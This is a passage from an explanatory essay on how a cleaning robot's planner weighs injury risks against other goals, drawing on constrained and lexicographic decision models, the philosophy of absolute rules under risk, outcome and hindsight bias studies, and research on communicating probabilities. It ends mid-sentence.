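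The thesis uses these values in three ways. The simplest version ranks violations first, then non-compliance under exceptions that the agent caused, and then reward. The second also accounts for which goals the agent can reach and whether it can do so with full compliance. The third allows for an agent that causes an exception while pursuing another legitimate goal, such as sharing electricity with neighbours. In six small test cases, an agent that maximised only reward behaved correctly in one, while the three versions did so in four, five and six respectively. Alcaraz wrote both the cases and the definition of correct behaviour, so the test shows that a program can apply the definition but not that people would agree with it.

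Each of Alcaraz's updates assumes that the agent's next action will be the best one for that value alone, as in HRA. The resulting values are therefore suitable for explaining responsibility, which depends on whether the agent *could* have avoided the exception, but not for forecasting what the agent will do.

### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Philosophers have a similar dispute about moral rules that hold whatever the consequences. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Jackson and Smith asked how such rules apply when one doesn't know whether an action breaks them. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) summarises their main example. A skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may be doing it on purpose. If it is always wrong to kill an innocent person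 intentionally, how certain must one be that the skier is not innocent before shooting?

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers and rejects them all:

- **Any chance of breaking the rule is too much.** Almost every action has some chance of breaking almost any rule. An absolute ban on punishing the innocent would end all criminal punishment, since no verdict is completely certain.
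- **The rule applies only when one is certain.** The rule then hardly ever applies, because almost nothing is certain.
- **The rule applies above some threshold.** Two actions can each be just below the threshold, and so permissible whether or not one does the other, while doing both is forbidden because their combined risk is above it.

The strictly ranked robot is closest to the first answer, but it compares risks instead of forbidding them, so it always has a permitted action. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, shows why comparing risks helps. Suppose a patient will die without treatment, and a doctor can choose between medicines with a 0.2, a 0.01 and a 0.00000001 chance of killing the patient. If a death had an infinite penalty, all three would have the same infinite expected penalty. A lexicographic rule correctly picks the third medicine. But it also forbids driving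 to a pharmacy to relieve a friend's headache, because the drive carries a tiny risk of a fatal accident.

Thresholds avoid this but let small risks add up. If the robot ignored risks of injury below 0.1 per cent per step, it could take a risk just under that at each of 1,000 steps, and the chance of at least one injury would be about 63 per cent. Defenders of thresholds can reply that the limit applies to the whole series of actions. Huemer objects that this would rule out criminal courts, because over millions of trials they are almost certain to convict an innocent person, however strict each trial is. If each juror had a personal limit instead, the standard of proof would depend on which trials the jurors had sat on before.

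Another reply is to apply the threshold to each person separately. A court system is certain to punish some innocent people, but any particular innocent person's risk is small. Huemer objects with the case of a soldier who can end a war in either of two ways. The soldier can shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being innocent, or let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. With a threshold of 10 per cent per person, the soldier may not shoot the man but may destroy the city, since no resident of the ten cities faces a risk above 10 per cent.

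Martin Smith combines a lexicographic ranking with a rule for ignoring negligible risks, an idea he credits to Chad Lee-Stronach. The rule removes every outcome whose probability is below a threshold before the remaining outcomes are compared. The result depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. If a robot ignored outcomes with a probability below 0.01 per cent, and 200 splinters of glass each had a 0.005 per cent chance of injuring someone, it could ignore every splinter although together they carried a risk of about 1 per cent. Smith's solution is to ignore outcomes for being *abnormal* rather than improbable. A planner that has only probabilities could not apply this rule.

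The question underlying the dispute is whether a rule about actions can also be a rule about probabilities. Some philosophers try to separate the two using the doctrine of double effect, which in its absolute form prohibits intentional harm to innocent people but not harm that one merely foresees. People may know their own intentions even when they do not know what will happen. Huemer replies that they may still not know whether the person they intend to harm is innocent, so the rule must still deal with probability.

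The cleaning robot's norm is that no person is injured at any time, but the robot can control only how likely injuries are. Its planner therefore follows a different rule and minimises the expected number of injuries before considering anything else. The robot could not truthfully tell its owner that it never puts people at risk, but it could say that no option it knew of had a lower expected number of injuries. Huemer would give up strict priority and multiply a large but finite weight by the probability of injury, as the original cleaning robot does.

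### Capping the chance of a violation

A constrained MDP keeps one quantity to minimise and sets limits on others. Suppose the robot has a fast and a slow plan for clearing up the glass. The fast plan takes 10 minutes and has a 30 per cent chance of injuring the person, while the slow plan takes 40 minutes and is completely safe. The robot has to minimise the average time while keeping the chance of injury at or below 10 per cent. If it takes the fast plan with probability x, the cap requires

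0.3x ≤ 0.1, so x ≤ 1/3

| Policy | Chance of injury | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 30% | 10 minutes |
| Always slow | 0% | 40 minutes |
| Fast one time in three | 10% | 30 minutes |

The best policy that respects the cap is therefore randomised, with the robot taking the fast plan one time in three. Shakerinava and colleagues explain that constrained MDPs can require such policies because they violate the independence axiom as well as continuity. In this example, the robot ranks the slow plan above the fast one because the fast one exceeds the cap. By independence, it should also rank always taking the slow plan above randomly taking the fast plan one time in three, but it prefers the random policy. A lexicographic MDP satisfies independence, and with discount factors below 1 it always has an optimal policy without random choices.

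The cap also implies a weight, though a designer may have chosen a cap precisely to avoid weighing injuries against time. If one injury counts as 100 minutes, the fast plan totals 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 40 minutes, the same as the slow plan. A robot that minimised a weighted sum would accept either plan only at this weight, so the robot with the cap behaves as if avoiding one injury were worth 100 minutes.

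Caps and slack are related. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) reports a result by Pineda and others that a constrained MDP can be turned into a sequence of lexicographic problems with slack. But a cap is an absolute limit, whereas the limit set by slack depends on the best the robot can achieve. If the safest plan had a 12 per cent chance of injury, no plan would meet a 10 per cent cap, and the robot would need another rule. Skalse and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that designers need not know in advance how much safety is possible.

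A capped policy can also depend on where the robot started. Suppose the cap covers a whole day, and in the morning there is a 50 per cent chance that the robot will face this choice once. It can then take the fast plan two times in three, because 0.5 × 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.1. When the glass breaks, the danger to the person is the same as in the earlier case, but the robot is twice as likely to take the fast plan because the glass might not have broken. To explain its choice, the robot would have to refer to risks that are already past.

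### The person on whom the draw fell

Suppose the draw selects the fast plan, and the person steps on the glass and asks why the robot did not take the slow plan. The robot took the fast plan because of a random number, not because of anything about the person or the room. Comparing the two plans can't explain the choice, because they tie at the penalty weight implied by the cap, and the robot would have had the same bars to show if it had taken the slow plan.

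Citing the cap does not explain much either. The chance of an injury was 10 per cent before the draw, but 30 per cent once the robot had drawn the fast plan. In 300 such homes, the robot would take the fast plan in about 100 and injure about 30 people, all in those 100 homes. The policy would save 3,000 minutes in total compared with always taking the slow plan.

The robot could truthfully say that the draw did not single anyone out and that everyone in the same situation faced the same risk. This is a good defence of a lottery when somebody has to bear a burden, such as when there is too little medicine for everyone. Here nobody had to be injured, because the slow plan was available and safe. The draw saved time, but the injured person may not have benefited from that. Huemer's example of the ten cities shows the same weakness on a larger scale, because choosing victims at random lowers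 each person's risk without reducing the harm.

The people who were not injured might have a complaint too. Many philosophers believe that people have a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm, as well as a right not to be harmed. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, notes that attempts to spell out the right against risk run into well-known puzzles. If there is such a right, the fairness of the draw does not settle whether the robot should have imposed the risk on anyone.

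An honest answer to the injured person would therefore have to say that a safe plan existed, that the designer allowed a 10 per cent chance of injury, and that the robot used all of it to save an average of ten minutes. The injured person can then ask the designer to defend the cap, instead of asking about the random draw. A designer who does not want to give that answer can forbid random choices, as Sukkerd and colleagues do when they search for alternative plans. The robot would then always take the slow plan.

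## Why do people judge the robot by what happened?

Suppose the same model of robot finds broken glass in two identical homes, and in both it waits one step before vacuuming. In the first home, the person walks in during that step and gets hurt, while in the second the person stays next door. Both robots took the same one-in-eight risk, so their decisions were equally bad. But the first owner will almost certainly judge the decision more harshly, and the second may never find out there was a risk.

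Luck also affects how people judge a robot that vacuums at once. The damage to the robot seems worth it if the person then walks across the clean floor, but a waste if the person stays next door all evening.

People judge a decision differently once they learn how it turned out, which psychologists call the outcome effect. This is a problem for any explanation based on component values or probabilities, because these figures describe what was likely to happen before the robot acted, while people usually ask for an explanation afterwards.

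### Lucky and unlucky surgeons

The classic experiment on the outcome effect is about surgery. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Each student read two versions of this case at different points in the questionnaire, one in which the operation succeeds and one in which the man dies. Other cases changed the illness or let the patient decide:

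| Decision | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heart surgery, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Liver surgery, physician decides | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver surgery, patient decides | 1.05 | 0.35 |

Students were told to rate the quality of the thinking behind the decision, which was identical within each pair. Across all pairs, they rated the successful version higher 44 per cent of the time, the failed version higher 9 per cent of the time, and both the same otherwise. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the effect would probably have been larger if each student had seen only one version.

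In other experiments, on monetary gambles, Baron and Hershey found that people also consider what would have happened otherwise. Participants rated the decision-maker's thinking as better when the rejected option would have ended badly. Similarly, the owner of a robot that vacuumed the glass at once will probably think less of the decision after learning that nobody came in.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery cases with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Participants had to correctly answer what percentage of patients died before they could continue, so they knew the risk when they rated the decision. The outcome effect was still large, with a Cohen's d between 0.77 and 1.1. This measure divides the gap between two groups' averages by the typical spread of the answers, and researchers usually call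 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, d was 0.64, though with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08). An owner who knows the odds and believes that outcomes should not count may therefore still judge the robot by what happened.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, put the physician's decision to a representative sample of 2,058 Americans. The average rating was 1.66 after success and 0.88 after death, and about a month later the same people gave ratings of 1.64 and 1.04. However, the stated risk of death also differed, from 8 per cent in the version where the operation succeeds to 2 per cent in the version where the patient dies. This difference makes the size of the effect hard to interpret, but it cannot explain the lower rating after death, since a lower risk should have raised the rating.

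Toubia and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, answer the question in place of each participant, based on that person's answers to other questions. These simulated participants approved of the decision regardless of the outcome. A designer who tested a robot's explanations only on simulated owners like these could miss the outcome effect, though newer models may imitate people better.

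### How a bad outcome raises the perceived risk

An owner often doesn't know how likely an injury was. The outcome can then affect the owner's judgement in a second way, by making the injury seem to have been more likely all along. This is hindsight bias, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975.

Fleischhut, Meder and Gigerenzer, in *Moral Hindsight*, measured its effect on moral judgements. They gave 671 people one of six dilemmas, such as whether a government may grow genetically modified maize to prevent famine when the crop might cause allergies and destroy food chains. A third of the participants did not learn what happened, a third learned that the harm occurred, and a third learned that it did not:

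| Outcome | Share who called the action impermissible | Average estimate of the chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 31% | 46% |
| Harm occurred | 43% | 61% |
| No harm occurred | 19% | 29% |

People who knew the outcome could not estimate the chance as if they did not know it, even when instructed to. The last row shows that people were more lenient after a good outcome than before they knew the outcome, so an owner whose robot takes a bad risk that turns out well may come to think the risk was acceptable.

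Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten experiments with 2,043 people on how perceived risk leads to blame. In the main story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. This year she spends the money meant for flood barriers on new kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other it floods the houses, killing a worker and two children. Participants who read about the flood thought it had been more likely, judged the farmer more negligent (meaning that she should have been aware of a substantial risk), and blamed her more.

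A statistical analysis suggested that these effects form a chain, in which the bad outcome raised the perceived probability, which raised perceived negligence, which raised blame. Once the analysis accounted for these steps, the outcome had no significant further effect on blame. Recklessness, which means knowingly taking a substantial risk, played no significant part. But the analysis cannot prove that people think in this order. Everyone answered the questions in the same sequence, from probability to punishment, and people who were already angry with the farmer might have chosen their earlier answers to fit that anger.

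Most people do not seem to endorse the outcome effect when they notice it. Kneer and Skoczeń had 84 people read both endings side by side, with a different farmer in each. About four in five gave the two farmers the same ratings for negligence and nearly the same for probability, and a smaller majority blamed them equally. In a second story, a driver tests a repaired car by speeding through an intersection and either hits another car or does not, and 86 per cent blamed both drivers equally. Kneer and Machery had reported a similar pattern in 2019. But an owner sees only one outcome, so never has the chance to notice the inconsistency.

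In the experiment by Fleischhut and colleagues, the outcome changed moral judgements only among the 274 people whose main reason was a trade-off between costs and benefits. Among the other 397, it still changed estimates of the probability, but not judgements of whether the action was permissible. Reward decomposition presents a robot's choice as this kind of trade-off. If the bars encourage owners to weigh costs against benefits, they could make owners' judgements depend more on luck. This is only a possibility, because nobody in the experiment saw such an explanation and participants chose their reasons after making their judgements.

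### Wrongness, blame and punishment

People can think that a robot acted wrongly, blame it, or want someone punished for what it did, and the outcome affects some of these judgements more than others. *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) used a story about a man who hears noises upstairs while his family is away. He goes up with a gun, a baseball bat or no weapon, and either disturbs a burglar, who is unharmed, or causes the death of a family friend.

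The 241 participants rated the man and the severity of the outcome on scales from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points each judgement rose for every extra point of severity. The last column leaves out the part of the effect that came from seeing the man as more negligent, more responsible for causing the outcome or more likely to have intended it.

| Judgement | Total effect of severity | Direct effect |
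|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Wrongness | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Blame | 0.35 | 0.07 (not significant) |

Most participants punished the man only if he was negligent and the outcome was bad. If he took a gun upstairs and merely startled a burglar, they thought he was negligent but hardly wanted to punish him. Punishment also depended most on the outcome in Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments. Even people who saw both outcomes side by side often punished the unlucky person more, and only about half chose the same punishment for both.

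Nobody can punish a vacuum cleaner, but its owner can return it and an injured person can sue the manufacturer. If these reactions work like punishment, luck will affect them even more than it affects opinions about whether the robot chose badly. A manufacturer whose robots take poor risks could then go a long time without complaints.

Carefulness also mattered. When the man was unarmed, participants rated his negligence as low, and the friend's death made no significant difference to any of their judgements. An earlier study with a similar story had found a small effect on blame even then. Nobes and colleagues varied the weapon themselves, so they could show that negligence affects blame and that people don't merely infer it afterwards to justify blaming someone.

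They also report earlier work by Nobes and Martin in which some people knew that a person had been careless before an accident, and others did not know whether the person had been careful. Both groups judged the person equally negligent. If a robot does not explain its precautions after an injury, people could likewise presume that it was careless.

The size of the outcome effect also depends on the question people are asked. Nobes and colleagues suggest that people focus on the action when asked how blameworthy someone is for it, but may focus on the harm when asked how much blame the person deserves. They cite a meta-analysis from 2000 that found an average correlation of only 0.17 between outcome severity and blame, so the large effects in some experiments may not be typical.

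### Three ways to reduce the effect

Kneer and Skoczeń tested three remedies, each with a new group of participants:

- **Estimating first.** Participants estimated the chance of a flood before they learned whether one occurred.
- **Considering both endings.** They read both possible endings and then learned which one had happened.
- **Hearing from an expert.** Along with the outcome, they read that an expert witness in court had put the chance of a flood that year at 5 per cent.

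The table shows the size of the outcome effect (Cohen's d) in the flood story:

| Remedy | Perceived probability | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimating first | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Considering both endings | Not significant | Not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Hearing from an expert | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.28 (not significant) | 0.38 | 0.63 |

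Asking people to estimate the probability first was the weakest remedy. It did not significantly reduce the outcome's effect on blame when Kneer and Skoczeń pooled both stories. They conclude that giving people an expert's figure worked best, and it did bring people's estimates of the probability closest together. But asking people to consider both endings left a smaller effect on punishment than the expert's figure did in both stories, and in the story about the driver, the effect on blame was no longer significant. None of the remedies eliminated the effect on punishment.

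These results give some reason to expect that a robot could reduce the outcome effect by stating the risk or describing what else could have happened. But the expert in the story had no stake in the case, whereas a robot would be stating the risk of its own decision. Even with the expert, more than half of the participants rated the chance of a flood above 5 per cent. Participants in the study by Aiyer and colleagues knew that the operation killed 8 per cent of patients and still showed a large outcome effect, so stating a probability does not always help much.

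A wrong figure from the expert would presumably have reduced blame just as much. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that courts should choose experts carefully because their figures have so much influence. A manufacturer has an interest in robots that report low risks, and an owner needs some way to tell whether those reports are true.

### When a bad outcome is evidence

Part of the outcome effect may be reasonable, because a bad outcome can be a sign that the risk was higher than it seemed. Baron and Hershey accept this when the person judging lacks some of the information the decision-maker had. They compare it to drawing a card from a deck of unknown composition, where a red card suggests that the deck has many red cards. If the deck is an ordinary one, and each card is put back and the deck reshuffled after every draw, a red card gives no new information about the deck.

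Nobes and colleagues argue that participants in these experiments are often in the first situation. People who read that the intruder was a burglar may never have considered that he could be a friend. People who read that he was a friend learned that the man's assumption was unsafe and revised their opinion of how careless the man had been. On this view, considering both endings works by giving everyone the same information, not by correcting a bias.

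The side-by-side experiments cannot settle this dispute, since both theories predict that the difference will shrink. The estimates in the experiment by Fleischhut and colleagues are harder to explain as reasonable learning, because the researchers asked participants what they would have thought *without* knowing the outcome. Learning from the outcome should not change their answer.

An owner can also reasonably doubt a robot's figures. Suppose the robot reports a 1 per cent risk of injury, and the owner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the true risk is 30 per cent. Then someone gets hurt. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the true risk was 30 per cent is now

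(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.03 / 0.039 ≈ 77%

The owner's overall estimate of the risk should rise from 3.9 per cent to about 23 per cent. An owner who now thinks the robot took a serious risk is not being irrational, even if the robot's figure was correct.

One harm is much weaker evidence against the robot's stated risk when that risk is high. If the robot had reported a 12.5 per cent risk and the owner had the same 10 per cent suspicion that it was really 30 per cent, an injury would raise that suspicion only to 21 per cent. A single accident therefore raises suspicion most when the robot has reported a very small risk.

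A record of earlier forecasts changes the calculation. Suppose the owner knows of 20 earlier occasions on which the robot reported a 1 per cent risk and nobody got hurt. Each of these occasions multiplies the odds that the true risk is 30 per cent by 0.7/0.99, or about 0.71:

| What the owner has seen | Chance that the true risk is 30% |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| One occasion without harm | 7% |
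| One occasion with harm | 77% |
| 20 occasions without harm, then one with harm | 0.3% |

This record lets the owner treat the injury as bad luck rather than the result of a 30 per cent risk. It is much weaker evidence against smaller errors. If the true risk were 3 per cent, there would still be a 54 per cent chance of 20 occasions without harm. Telling a risk of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent takes hundreds of occasions, more than most households will ever provide, so the record would have to combine forecasts from many robots.

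The forecasts in such a record should be calibrated, meaning that harm follows about 1 per cent of the 1 per cent forecasts, about 10 per cent of the 10 per cent forecasts, and so on. The robot has to store each forecast before the outcome, because hindsight bias may distort a forecast that someone reconstructs later.

Calibration is difficult to check when the robot prevents the harm it forecast. If it vacuums the glass, nobody can observe whether the glass would have injured someone. But the injury forecast depends on the forecast that the person will walk in with probability 0.125, which the robot can check whether or not it vacuums. It should also check the forecasts for the plans it chose separately from the rest, because a robot that always picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk will tend to pick plans whose risk it has underestimated. Its risk forecasts can therefore be accurate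 on average but too low for the plans it chooses.

### Whether luck should matter

If the probabilities are known and correct, we learn nothing more about the decision from its outcome. Philosophers disagree about whether the outcome should affect blame even then. According to a principle associated with Kant, people are responsible only for what they can control. Yet many philosophers have thought it natural to blame a driver who kills a child more than an equally careful driver who meets no child on the road. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams drew attention to this conflict, which is called the problem of moral luck.

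Kneer and Skoczeń argue that there is not much of a problem, because most people who directly compare the lucky and the unlucky person blame both equally. But about a quarter of their participants did not, and a majority can be wrong about morality. The survey shows that the intuition that luck affects blame is less common than philosophers assumed, which weakens one reason for believing in moral luck but doesn't refute moral luck.

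People can base punishment and compensation on outcomes without claiming that someone who caused harm by bad luck acted worse. Nobes and colleagues suggest that people punish accidental harm because this discourages others from causing it. Baron and Hershey add that it is usually hard to find out what someone knew, and that a severe outcome is a clue to negligence. Compensation can depend on outcomes because it covers losses. If the robot makes the same decision in two homes and someone steps on the glass in only one, the manufacturer can owe that person money for medical bills and owe nothing to the person in the other home.

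### Judgements of machines

The experiments so far in this section asked participants to judge people or governments, so they are indirect evidence about robots. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments, with 1,638 people in total, in which an automated vehicle had to stay in its lane or swerve. Either action could lead to a collision with another road user. Participants knew the probabilities in some versions but not in others.

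In the first experiment, preferences changed considerably with the stated probabilities, but less when the probabilities were unknown. People considered staying in the lane and braking hard a reasonable default, even when swerving had a lower expected loss. Mobility Lab, a transport website, reports a similar result from a German study that compared human and automated drivers. When the risk to a bystander was unknown, 70 per cent favoured staying in the lane for both kinds of driver.

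The second experiment by Meder and colleagues tested the outcome effect. After the vehicle had hit someone, participants' judgements of staying in the lane were less subject to outcome and hindsight effects than their judgements of swerving. This is awkward for a planner that minimises expected cost, because people's opinion of its choice will depend more on luck when it departs from the default.

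The cleaning robot's default behavior is not obvious. People may expect a vacuum cleaner to vacuum whatever is on the floor, or they may see stopping as the default, like an emergency brake. If they see stopping as the default, they might judge a robot that waited beside the glass relatively leniently after an injury, even though waiting has by far the highest expected penalty.

The cleaning robot also differs from the people in the other experiments because it calculates the chance of an injury before it acts, which could affect how much it is blamed. The farmer believed there would be no flood, and participants blamed her for not recognising the risk. If the robot accepts a risk and someone gets hurt, stating the probability may persuade the owner that the injury was unlikely, but it also shows that the robot took the risk knowingly. Fleischhut and colleagues suggest that people may expect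 experts and authorities to foresee more than others do. Owners may well expect the same of a robot that reports its risks to the nearest tenth of a per cent.

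## What should the robot say, before and after the fact?

Once the planner has the probability and weight of every violation, designers must decide how the robot puts them into words. Few studies have looked at how people understand risks stated by robots, so designers have to borrow most of their guidance from medicine, where many studies have looked at how patients understand the risks of diseases and drugs.

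The largest source is Making Numbers Meaningful, a set of systematic reviews of 316 papers published up to 2020. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) compares the reviews' 1,119 findings with 35 recommendations from an international group of experts. No finding contradicted the recommendations, but many of the recommendations had only weak support. In these reviews, "strong" evidence means that credible studies agree, though the effect may be small.

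### Numbers, words and pictures

The chance that the person walks in during one time step is 12.5 per cent, which is the same as 125 in 1,000 or 1 in 8. People tend to perceive "1 in 8" as the largest of the three. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) found this effect in 16 of 22 comparisons, and no difference between percentages and rates such as 125 in 1,000. *Communicating with Patients about Harms and Risks* recommends "a one in five chance" as an easy format, but this format tends to make the risk look bigger.

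That guide calls the format a natural frequency, but Ancker and colleagues reserve the term for counts that follow one group of cases as it divides. Suppose 2 per cent of the shiny objects on the floor are broken glass, and the robot's camera flags 90 per cent of the glass and 5 per cent of the others. Most people cannot tell from these percentages how often a flagged object is glass. Counts make this much easier. Of 1,000 shiny objects, 20 are glass and 980 are harmless. The camera flags 18 of the glass objects and 49 of the harmless ones, so 18 of the 67 flagged objects are glass.

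In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students answered 45 per cent of Bayesian problems correctly when the numbers were given as counts and 7 per cent when they were given as probabilities. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* reports a smaller gap in an early experiment by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 48 per cent with counts and 22 per cent with probabilities. Counts help when someone has to combine several chances, but for a single chance, "13 in 100" has no consistent advantage over "13 per cent".

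Words such as "uncommon" convey probabilities much less accurately than numbers do. The European Commission once proposed standard terms for side effects, with "uncommon" meaning a 0.1 to 1 per cent chance and "common" meaning 1 to 10 per cent. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten randomised trials in which people read a leaflet with either the term or the number. Their estimates were 11 percentage points higher with "uncommon" than with the number, and 35 points higher with "common".

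An error of this size would matter a great deal for the glass robot. Suppose a warned person has a 0.1 per cent chance of forgetting and stepping on the glass, and the robot calls this "uncommon". An owner who took the word to mean 11 per cent would put the expected penalty for injury at 4,400 points instead of 40, and would think the robot reckless for not vacuuming.

Adding a number to a verbal description helps people judge a risk. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who saw both gave lower and more accurate estimates than people who saw words alone, and the effect was large (partial η² = 0.36 for the estimates). But people misread numbers too. In the trials that reported accuracy, only 9 to 50 per cent of participants who saw a number gave the correct chance afterwards.

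The robot also has to choose how to state the difference between options. It could truthfully say that vacuuming instead of warning would reduce the chance of injury by 100 per cent, or by 0.1 percentage points. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, found that relative differences, such as the 100 per cent figure, make an effect seem larger and make people more willing to act on it. They rate the evidence on perceived size as strong, though it consists of only two findings.

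An icon array is a grid of small figures, for instance 100, with the affected ones in colour. People perceive a larger chance if the unaffected figures are left out. Adding the full grid to a rate such as "4 in 100" made no difference in nine of ten findings, so it is safe to add. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, report that people remember the number better if the icons are human figures rather than blocks, and that arithmetic with rates is easier when all the rates are out of the same total.

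Five findings showed that a range or another display of uncertainty made the chance seem larger or more worrying than a single figure did, but others showed no difference. The robot also has to state what its figure is a share of, which "The chance of injury is 13 per cent" does not do. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* criticises a similar sentence, "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", because it doesn't specify which people it refers to.

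### Uncertainty stated by chatbots and robots

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 Americans a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some versions included sources or a statement of confidence, such as "high" or 85 per cent. Stating high confidence raised the answer's perceived accuracy only from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale.

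Once the participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected trust significantly, but whether the answer was right had a very large effect (d = 1.94). Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and 0.41 after low-confidence ones, perhaps only because trust in the confident answers started higher. Unlike a wrong answer, a single injury does not prove a robot's forecast of 0.1 per cent wrong, though people may still react as if it did.

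Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or came from the source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest study of robots, *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*. They recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101. Each participant considered 16 household tasks for a robot arm, such as moving a pot from the sink to the stove. Depending on the task, participants saw up to four pieces of information: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely failure, its success rate on a similar past task, and how it had failed at that task. They then watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing.

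| Information | Share who found it useful |
|---|---|
| Success rate on a similar task | 84% |
| Estimated success rate | 79% |
| Past failure on a similar task | 71% |
| Most likely failure | 63% |

Only the estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions, which were still right just 62 per cent of the time. About as many participants preferred real data as preferred estimates. The "estimates" were the robots' measured success rates, so the study shows how people use accurate forecasts but didn't test how they cope with bad ones. The tasks posed little danger to anyone. In a follow-up with 14 people and a real robot, one participant wanted to know whether a failure would "damage anything or anyone".

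A language model could phrase the robot's explanation, but the numbers should come from the planner. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14 per cent of uncertain cases when it answered in words, and in 80 per cent when it had to give a number. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding by Jackson and colleagues that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a situation is severe or the user sounds anxious, and both are likely after someone has stepped on glass. A program should therefore check that the final text still includes the planner's figures.

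### Before the robot acts

The earlier case, in which a warned person has a 0.1 per cent chance of forgetting, is a good test for explanations. The robot with weights gives the warning, while the robot that minimises the average over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes and the robot with a strict ranking both vacuum. The explanations below apply the medical findings to these choices, and nobody has tested them on users.

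The robot with weights could send its owner this message:

> The robot will warn the person about the broken glass and leave it on the floor. In 1,000 situations like this, the warning would interrupt a phone call in about 800, and somebody would forget it and get hurt in about 1. Vacuuming the glass would hurt nobody but would damage the robot every time. The robot's settings treat one injury as being as bad as 200 cases of damage. On that scale, the drawbacks of the warning, including the dirty floor, are on average about 70 per cent as bad as damaging the robot, so it chose the warning. You can remove the remaining risk by sweeping up the glass.

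| Part | Why it is there | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Both options | The owner cannot judge a choice without knowing the alternative | Tested with a robot's routes through a building |
| Counts out of 1,000 | The owner can compare them directly | Tested with medical risks |
| One injury against 200 cases of damage | It separates severity from chance and lets the owner dispute the weight | Inferred |
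| The 70 per cent | It shows that the robot added up the drawbacks, and how close the choice was | Inferred |
| Avoiding damage | It names the norm that decided | Inferred |
| Sweeping up the glass | It tells the owner how to prevent the harm | Medical advice |

The owner may also want to know how wrong the forecast could be. The robot would vacuum if the chance of forgetting were above 2.4 in 1,000. If the designer can only say that the chance is between 0.5 and 4 in 1,000, the better choice is uncertain, and the robot should report both that range and the 2.4 in 1,000 threshold.

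The robot that looks at the worst 5 per cent can state the same facts, but needs a different reason:

> The robot will vacuum the glass, although this will damage it. It compares its options by the average of their worst 5 per cent of outcomes. If it gave a warning instead, one outcome in 1,000 would be an injury. The worst 50 would include that injury, and on average they would count four and a half times as much as the damage. Averaged over all 1,000 outcomes, the warning would have been the better choice.

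A manufacturer might prefer to drop the last sentence. Without it, the owner would not learn that the robot damaged itself because of its cautious rule, or that a robot with the same weights and a different rule would still be intact.

For the strictly ranked robot, the reason is shorter:

> The robot will vacuum the glass, although this will damage the robot. It puts reducing the chance of injury before everything else, however small the reduction. Here vacuuming lowers that chance from 0.1 per cent to zero, so the damage did not count against it.

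These two robots do the same thing in this case, so an owner could easily accept the wrong explanation for either one. The mistake would show if the chance of forgetting were 0.01 per cent. The robot that looks at the worst 5 per cent of outcomes would then give the warning, because the average penalty for warning in those outcomes would be about 185 points, compared with 200 for vacuuming. The strictly ranked robot would still vacuum.

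### After the event

Suppose the robot could not warn anyone and vacuumed the glass at once, and the person stayed next door. The owner comes home ten minutes later and asks why the robot did not just wait. If a time step lasts one minute, the robot could answer:

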